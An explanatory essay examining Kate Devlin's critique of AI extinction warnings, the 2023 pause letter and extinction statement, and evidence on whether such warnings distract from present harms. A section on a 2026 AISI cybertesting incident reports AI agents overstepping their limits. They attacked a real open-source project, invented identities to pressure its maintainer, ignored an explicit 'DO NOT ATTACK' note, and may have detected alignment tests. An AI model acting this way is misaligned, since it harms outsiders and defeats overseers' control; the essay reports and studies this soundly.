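# Kate Devlin on extinction warnings and the present harms of AI

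## Kate Devlin and the AI warnings of 2023

Kate Devlin is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society at King's College London. She argues that governments should regulate AI because of the harms that AI systems and their production already cause, including discrimination and exploited labour, and not because a superintelligent machine might one day end humanity. She made this case in *Rogue Drones and Tall Tales*, an article published in the British newspaper Byline Times on 9 June 2023.

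Ten days earlier the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. In March a longer open letter had asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been public for only six months. Press coverage of a supposed existential threat had "snowballed" since the March letter, according to BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

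### Career and research

Devlin came to computing from archaeology, which she studied for her first degree at Queen's University Belfast. She worked for a while as a digger, then took a master's degree in computer science at Queen's and a doctorate at Bristol on perception, light and colour. According to her curriculum vitae, she then returned to an archaeology and anthropology department for two years before teaching computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, for twelve. She moved to the Department of Digital Humanities at King's in 2018 and became a professor in 2024. When she wrote the Byline Times article, she was a Reader, one rank below professor.

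Devlin studies how people respond to machines. From 2015 to 2020, as she explained in Humanists UK's *Humanism and the dawn of artificial intelligence* (2023), most of her research concerned intimacy and technology, from sex tech to companion chatbots. Her book *Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots* came out in 2018. One episode from those years seems to resemble the AI warnings of 2023. Headlines were warning that sex robots would spread worldwide and ruin human relationships. Devlin found that hardly any existed, and became curious about why people believed the story and what they wanted from it. By 2023, she had therefore already spent years on a gap between what newspapers reported about a technology and what engineers had built.

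That background gives her authority on how people live with machines, but less on when a laboratory might build a superintelligence, which is an engineering forecast. The same caution applies to many who signed the extinction warning, including philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic researchers.

Several of her roles connect research with policy. King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin* lists her as Chair-Director of the university's Digital Futures Institute and a co-investigator of Responsible AI UK, a £31 million publicly funded programme on developing AI to benefit people and communities. She also sits on the board of Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights and freedoms in the UK. In 2026 her team surveyed 2,055 UK adults about AI, according to Roar News' *The Imminent Burst*.

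Devlin's newest post is on the College of Experts, which the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed to DSIT College of Experts* (2026). The department chose 71 members from nearly 1,200 applicants. Members volunteer for up to five days a year, on anything from a short conversation to a peer review, so the post gives her access to policymakers but no power over policy. She described it as a chance to bring policymakers evidence of how AI affects people's everyday lives.

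### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. For example, people could survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes AI existential safety as work to prevent risks at least as morally significant as extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a range from loss of control to extinction. On either account, a warning can be about existential risk without using the word "extinction".

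Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. It goes further than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can compete with people at almost any task. People often discuss superintelligence and existential risk together, but someone can doubt superintelligence and still worry about existential risk, for instance because people might use a much more limited system to design a weapon. Devlin's article is aimed specifically at superintelligence.

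Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Designers have to express their intention as an instruction or as a score for the system to maximise, and a system can satisfy either one while defeating its purpose. Devlin illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. She takes the problem seriously, and co-wrote a 2025 paper on aligning language models.

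Two overlapping research communities work on these questions. People in AI ethics are concerned mainly with fairness, rights and power, and mostly study systems already in use, while people in AI safety are concerned mainly with severe accidents, misuse and loss of control, and often study systems that do not exist yet. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) recommends listening for vocabulary, because one camp describes the dangers of AI in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics or integrity, and others in terms of security or economics. Vocabulary is a decent starting guide, but it is not reliable. Devlin's concerns are those of AI ethics, yet in July 2025 she spoke at a summer school on "safe and trusted AI". According to *Without interdisciplinarity there can be no responsibility* (Devlin, 2025), her subject was responsible AI as a social and human challenge as well as a technical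 one.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the earlier document, which is dated 22 March 2023. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

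The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The pause was to be public, verifiable and binding on all the main developers. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

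The proposed pause was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, explains that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market, and that very few companies could train models of that size. The institute suggested measuring "more powerful" by the total computation used in a training run.

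The signatories also made a second group of demands, separate from the pause, most of which would be useful even to someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy. They wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

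The letter's account of the dangers was also mixed. The first two of its four best-known questions are about machines flooding information channels with propaganda and about the automation of jobs. The last two are about "nonhuman minds" that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about the loss of control of civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction". It also does not mention three of the harms that Devlin lists in her article: discrimination, the treatment of data workers (the people who label and moderate training material) and the water that data centres use for cooling. Nine days later, the institute named discrimination, effects on labour and environmental damage in its FAQ, and added that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

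The letter cites work from both research communities. Its first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, prominent figures in AI ethics, and its second is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it.

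Prominent signatories included Bengio and Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and a few researchers at DeepMind also signed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the online version now shows 31,810.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the later document, *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not ask for a pause, a regulator, a law or a budget, and they do not name a deadline or a responsible body.

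The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hendrycks hoped the statement would prompt others to think about policies. The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show experts how many of their peers shared that concern.

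The sentence does not mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety did in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center called it crucial to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel, and Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. But a press release reaches fewer people than the sentence it accompanies, and the signatories had endorsed only the sentence.

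More than 350 people had signed on the first day, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, executives from Microsoft, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google. No leaders from Meta signed, and neither did Musk or Wozniak this time. At least six people signed both documents: Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, Andrew Barto, Yi Zeng and Gillian Hadfield.

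Altman signed only the second. The confusion arose because his name appeared on the pause letter for a time. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, noticed it appear and then vanish. Gorrell, a journalist at the news site Pirate Wires, asked the institute, whose officer Anthony Aguirre replied that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that staff had removed them. Altman's name then appeared on the list again. In April Altman criticised the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saying it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Dixit (2023), in *Lacked technical nuance*. Altman and Gates did sign in May, when the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

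Any argument based on the signatories' motives therefore has to distinguish between the two documents. The March letter would have stopped the leading companies' largest training runs, and none of the three chief executives is among its prominent signatories. All three signed the May statement, which would not have stopped any work. Meyer suspected that its lack of detail attracted signatories because it made the technology sound powerful while leaving the companies' options open. That is a guess about motives, and Hendrycks's explanation, that a short text gathers more names, fits the same facts. Meyer's suspicion also does little to explain why many academics with no AI company to protect signed the statement.

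### How much Devlin has said

Devlin has said little in print about extinction warnings. Only her June 2023 article argues the matter at any length, and it is a newspaper column that condenses its argument and includes jokes. The other main text is a 2026 interview with Byline Times, *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, which covers extinction in a few sentences. Devlin recalled that a few years earlier the main narrative had been about a superintelligence or some event that would wipe out humanity. "That moved on," she said, to jobs and the fear of being left behind. She did not say whether her opinion of the warnings had changed. Most of what she said about AI's place in society concerned who controls it, whether people have consented to its use, and the labour and water it requires.

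Devlin's priorities were in place before the company heads signed the extinction statement. In her Humanists UK interview, which appeared on 10 May 2023, between the pause letter and the statement, she spoke of discrimination and bias, of technology companies that make decisions without considering the people affected, and of AI as a struggle over power. She mentioned neither extinction from AI nor a pause.

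Devlin's other work has different stated subjects. In October 2023 she discussed the social and ethical implications of robotics on a podcast, Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 57*. She also wrote a guest post on AI and the press, *Media vs. the machine*, and a 2025 article for Index on Censorship about chatbots that imitate the dead. Her academic publications deal mostly with intimacy, inequality and the design of AI systems.

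There is little evidence of Devlin's own views here, and statements by people around her can't be assumed to represent them. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) collected reactions from five researchers. One of them, Peta Masters, accused leading developers of hyping the dangers of their products to stay "in the driver's seat". Devlin was not a contributor, though she might have written something similar. Open Rights Group also campaigned over the summit, but its statements can't be attributed to Devlin just because she sits on its board.

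## Devlin's objections to warnings about superintelligence

*Rogue Drones and Tall Tales* opens with the visit of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to London in late May 2023 as part of a world tour. On stage at University College London, he answered questions that Devlin describes as "carefully selected and pre-approved". The trip also gave him a chance to meet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Devlin makes fun of how often Altman says "super", which leads into her subject, superintelligence, the big threat that worried him.

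Near the end of the article, Devlin writes that "it's okay to keep one eye on the distant future", provided that work starts on the harms already happening. She also quotes the UK's national AI strategy, which commits the government to looking at both extreme risks from AGI and existing threats. She therefore disagrees with the warnings over what to prioritise and why to regulate. How much attention the distant future deserves depends on how near and how likely the danger is. Devlin gives three reasons for keeping that attention small: superintelligence is a long way off, the people warning about it may profit from the warning, and alignment failures come from badly worded orders.

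### How far off superintelligence is

In June 2023 Devlin wrote of superintelligence that "we aren't anywhere near that point – and might never be". It is hard to dispute that superintelligence might never arrive, since the same is true of almost anything. Her claim that we aren't anywhere near it is a forecast, and the article gives no argument for it.

In a July 2026 interview with Byline Times, Devlin said that language models do not have to return something true, but that "they have to return something that is plausible". She also called generative AI "a solution looking for a problem", though she exempted other machine learning, which she credited with good work in medical imaging and mapping. She was talking about chatbots, not superintelligence. If her remarks apply to superintelligence as well, they suggest a limit on its abilities, because a system built to sound right should do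 badly at tasks where its answers have to be correct.

Mathematics is such a place. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says it was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification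 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

A check like that rejects steps that are plausible but false. Devlin's remark may still be a fair description of how a model produces text, but it reveals little about what the model can achieve when something outside it reliably rejects the errors, because many guesses filtered this way can lead to discoveries. Most chatbot requests have no such filter, so her point holds up much better for everyday use.

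Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so expert help explains part of the Riemann result. It explains less of OpenAI's October release of several hundred mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Superintelligence would take far more than mathematics, however, and people disagree about what the Riemann proof implies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also raises the opposite possibility, that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics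 and coding, and that models able to solve the hardest problems in those fields may still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody yet knows which view is right. The proof could also foreshadow faster progress, because the work behind it seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable.

Williams reports that the proof came sooner than forecasters had expected. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. These famous problems include the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050.

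If by "near" Devlin meant within a year or two, none of this shows that she was wrong in 2023, because three and a half years later nobody has built a superintelligence. If she meant that the prospect was too remote to plan for, the results of 2026 make that harder to defend. Her "might never be" could still turn out to be right. "A solution looking for a problem" is too strong for generative AI in general, which had already proved useful in mathematics when she said it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. The technology's use in mathematics has no bearing on her separate complaint that companies push it into products where nobody asked for it.

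Devlin also said in July 2026 that chatbots have no consciousness and feel nothing. That may well be true, but it doesn't help determine whether AI is dangerous. She had already made the reason clear in her article, where she wrote that the trouble with the imagined drone was not "a sentient drone with bad intentions".

### Who would gain from a moratorium

Devlin wrote that "a cynic might wonder" whether a Silicon Valley company has a vested interest in keeping its lead "by asking for a moratorium on AI progress". She added that new letters calling for a halt seemed to arrive every week, "signed by the very people who make the technologies", and asked where their concern had been while they were building the technologies.

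This runs together the March letter, which asked for a moratorium, and the May statement, which the heads of the leading companies signed.

The proposed pause would also have put OpenAI's lead at risk, because rivals could have kept training until they matched GPT-4 while OpenAI stood still. Companies that were behind had more to gain, so the suspicion fits signatories such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI better than it fits Altman. If the leading companies did want a moratorium, they could also have simply stopped. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* noted two years later that they had not heeded the letter.

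Large companies might welcome talk of distant catastrophe because it leads to rules that only they can afford to follow, such as expensive licences. This version of Devlin's suspicion is plausible, and better than one that depends on a moratorium.

Even if this is entirely true of the three chief executives, a motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, so the sensible response is to discount their signatures and consider the rest. Bengio, Russell, Hinton and many other academics also signed. They could be mistaken, and academics have their own interests, such as funding and attention. But the signatories' interests have no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control.

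Devlin's question about timing has some force against the executives, who were warning about a technology they were still racing to build, but it does little to weaken the warning itself, which predates their products. Williams notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making it for about a decade.

### Drones, Midas and badly worded orders

In early June 2023 most British daily papers carried a story about an AI-enabled drone that had killed its operator in a simulated test. The story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May. In his account, the system earned points for destroying missile sites. It lost points because the human operator sometimes told it to hold back, so it killed the operator.

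No such test had taken place. Hamilton admitted that he "misspoke", and the Air Force said it had run no such simulation, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn*. In a correction that Gizmodo reproduced, the society called the story a hypothetical thought experiment "based on plausible scenarios and likely outcomes".

Devlin used the episode mainly as an example of bad reporting, but she also wrote that the story, though untrue, illustrates the alignment problem: "we, the human operators, have given an order that is badly worded". She compared it with the enchanted brooms in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and with King Midas, who "wasn't specific enough" when he asked for his golden touch.

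Researchers call this a misspecified goal, and it happens in real systems. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, gave DefenseScoop the example of a program that learned to play Tetris. It paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose. The program needed no cunning or malice to do this, because pausing met its goal of not losing. Scharre's view supports Devlin's reading. He thought that most surprising behaviour in such systems came from misspecified goals, not from a machine grasping its situation and turning on its controller.

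However, Devlin quoted only the first half of Hamilton's story. In the second half, the humans train the drone not to kill the operator by taking away points if it does. The drone then destroys the communication tower that the operator uses to call off the strike. The story is still fiction, but its lesson is less comforting than that of Midas, because better wording closes one loophole without removing the drone's reason to look for others. To fix the order completely, the operators would have had to foresee every way the drone could earn points.

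Careful wording may not prevent another kind of failure, even in principle. Developers train a modern model by adjusting it many times so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The model picks up whatever tendency fitted the training cases, and several tendencies may fit them equally well. Suppose that a model earns its score by finishing tasks, and that in training the quickest way to finish almost never breaks a rule. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" then earn the same score, so training does not favour either. The difference appears later, on a hard task where the permitted routes fail, and the model may then fail to follow its instructions, even if they are perfectly clear.

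An incident in July 2026 looks at least partly like a case of this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well several models could attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off safeguards that the public versions of such models have.

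The wording of the prompts played a part. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, and it had no instruction against deceiving people. AISI concluded that this "does not fully explain the behaviours", because the model acted the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by replaying the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that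 an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's working notes, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A defender of Devlin's view can fairly point to the other 22, where a plain order worked after many relevant facts had not. Operators would also normally put a ban in their opening instructions, whereas here it sat in the notes beside statements that contradicted it. But the three attacks differ from the Midas story, because Midas got exactly what he asked for and the model did what it had been directly ordered not to do.

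Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, and that the model's training in good conduct carried over poorly from answering questions to long, difficult work. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether these models behaved better or were just better at detecting tests. These findings all come from cybersecurity exercises and may not hold elsewhere.

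A failed attack on one software project is a long way from human extinction, but the case does undermine the idea that alignment is a matter of phrasing, or a problem that only superintelligence would raise. In October AISI (2026) defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". The Midas story does not include that last part. Devlin may no longer hold the simple view that alignment is a matter of phrasing. In the July 2026 interview she said that telling a language model to return only true things "doesn't work", because it will "just lie more convincingly in another direction". This problem is much closer to the story of the drone and the communication tower than to that of Midas.

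### Whether the extinction narrative has moved on

Devlin said in the same interview that the extinction narrative had "moved on". She was describing a change in what people mostly talk about, not claiming that the risk had gone away.

The campaign against superintelligence had continued. In October 2025, nine months before the interview, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This goes much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. CyberScoop counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Bengio, Hinton, Steve Wozniak, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute now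 shows a count of 134,015 beside the statement. Supporters worry about unemployment, civil liberties and national security as well as extinction, so signing does not always indicate belief in the worst case.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, a later document on the institute's list, is closer to the fears about jobs that Devlin described. In it, a broad coalition objects to companies replacing people in more and more roles and to power concentrating in unaccountable institutions.

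Signatures do not measure how much attention a subject gets. Devlin could be right that most people now hear more about jobs than about extinction, even while a smaller group presses its case harder than it did in 2023.

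## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Devlin's complaint was mostly about newspapers. In June 2023 she wrote that many researchers objected to the silence on bias, sustainability and exploited labour, "but that doesn't make for good clickbait". Readers got doom-laden headlines, she argued, while the threats that AI already posed were "the stories that aren't being told". She seems to imply that the doom stories displaced the others but doesn't say so outright, as other people who share her concerns have.

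The distraction claim combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that warnings of extinction make the public or the press care less about present harms. The second is that funders pay for work on extinction at the expense of work on bias or labour. The third is that governments write rules and build institutions for hypothetical systems and neglect the ones in use. Devlin's article is mainly about attention. It touches on regulation and does not mention research funding.

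All of these are claims about cause. They are true only if present harms get less attention or money than they would have without the warnings, and nobody can observe that directly. Showing that extinction gets a lot of press, or that a government spends more on one problem than on another, isn't enough.

### Others who made the claim

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* contains comments on the extinction statement from ten academics, not including Devlin. Three called the warning a distraction. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat. He said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems", such as prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried about the erosion of democracy,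 a problem she thought the heads of certain companies did not want to face.

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute went further and called the warnings "a distraction technique". In her view, talk of what AI might do shifts attention away from the people and companies that build it while governments are working out how to regulate them. Her claim assumes the distraction is deliberate, which is hard to establish, but the warnings could distract people even if no one meant them to.

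Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, thought that extinction risk "should indeed be discussed and mitigated", but her highest priority was human shortsightedness, such as job losses without any plan for retraining. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued that it is prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat unless someone can prove that they could not eliminate humanity. He also advised people to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading" from industry. Devlin takes superintelligence less seriously than Liakata does, but she is willing to keep "one eye on the distant future", which puts her closer to Liakata than to Sharkey.

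On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The harms they listed included dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on a person's postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

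They demanded "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work after it. They argued that tackling present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask Sunak to ignore those risks. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the group's policy manager Abby Burke added that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. Devlin's position is close to theirs.

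### Whether the two sets of problems compete

Brauner and Chan, two academics who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (August 2023). They said the objection they had heard most often was that extinction warnings distract from present harms. They called the choice between present and future harms a false one, because both have the same causes.

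One such cause is that nobody has solved the alignment problem. Brauner and Chan's example is an algorithm meant to allocate health care according to need. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and since less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. As in the Midas problem, the goal the system was given differed from what people wanted. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

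Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more funding for research on safety and social effects. Audits are the most convincing example of a policy that addresses both present harms and extinction risk. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they might one day catch a system that is evading human control. But the overlap is incomplete. Monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power doesn't help a badly paid content moderator, and an audit of a model's behaviour reveals little about the water that its data centre uses. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. They show that some policies would serve both causes, but not that busy politicians will choose those policies.

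A bolder reply is that present harms could add up to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harms from existing systems may magnify other existential risks. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets out a similar idea in three steps. First, AI causes several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lower wages. Second, these harms interact, and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, the total damage is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. For instance, disinformation might paralyse a government just as it has to deal with mass unemployment or an engineered disease.

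Bales describes a catastrophe that does not require a superintelligence to seize power. He assumes that people and their institutions still run the world, that change is slow enough for them to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

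If Bales is right, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on disinformation and surveillance. But the argument applies to present harms only if they contribute to a catastrophe. It offers little reason to improve how data workers are treated, which Devlin objects to because it harms them.

Experts who rank the risks together do not divide them neatly into present and future. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They gave the highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The top four scored between 3.47 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their exact order means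 little.

The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. They put it at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, among them environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Devlin could fairly cite that result, but "catastrophic" included a loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, both much less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. And a survey of experts' concerns cannot show whether talk of one risk reduces attention to another.

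### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention with three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Across the three studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

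The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That fits Devlin's remark that "news framing shapes our perceptions". But the headlines did not lower concern about present harms. In the February study they raised the capability rating for present harms by 0.18 points, and in June the rise was smaller and statistically weak. People also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading the existential headlines.

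In the May study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger June study found no drop. But only the May study had British participants, and everyone in the June study was American, so the failure to replicate is a little less reassuring for Britain, where most of Devlin's readers were.

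*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to the extinction warnings, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a participant can raise every rating at once, but an editor has limited space. Devlin was complaining about what newspapers print, and Hoes and Gilardi supplied the headlines themselves, so they could not find out which stories newspapers would have printed without the warnings. Testing her complaint would require counting British news stories about bias or data workers before and after spring 2023. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is suitably cautious. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation.

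The evidence about attention over time is rougher. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that web searches for AI ethics grew or held steady while the warnings spread. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) But ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI in those months, so searches about ethics could have held steady and still been lower than they would have been without the warnings.

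### Public money

In 2023, Britain awarded £100 million to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce and £31 million to Responsible AI UK. The dates of the awards limit how well comparing them tests the claim about money.

Ministers announced the £100 million on 24 April, five weeks before the extinction statement. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was meant to build national capability in large AI models, spread their use through the economy, and make them safe and reliable. Ministers renamed what was then the Foundation Model Taskforce on 7 September, "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The warnings may well have influenced that shift, and if so, they drew the taskforce away from helping Britain adopt AI. Nothing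 in either announcement suggests that research on bias lost money.

The UK government announced the £31 million on 14 June, two weeks after the extinction statement, in *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The money went to a consortium led by the University of Southampton, and *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) names Devlin as the leader of the King's College London share. The kind of research she favours therefore won public money at the height of the extinction warnings, five days after her article appeared. Funders usually take months to choose such projects, so the award doesn't show that the warnings did no damage. It does mean that Devlin, like the company executives, has a professional interest in the outcome, since she benefits when governments put more of their AI budgets into her kind of research.

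The gap has since widened. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to spend £240 million on the AI Security Institute over the four years to March 2030, to maintain its current operations. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds Responsible AI UK, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same period, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, but that total covers the whole field, so it is a poor guide to spending on fairness or labour.

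Someone with Devlin's priorities can reasonably object to this division, but it isn't evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Ministers who had never heard of extinction risk might have spent the £240 million on computer chips. Much of the institute's work also concerns things people can already do with AI, such as cyberattacks and fraud.

### Regulation and institutions

Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that lawmakers had abandoned present harms, and judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The researchers accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator who worried only about extinction might see little point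 in making developers clean biased training data.

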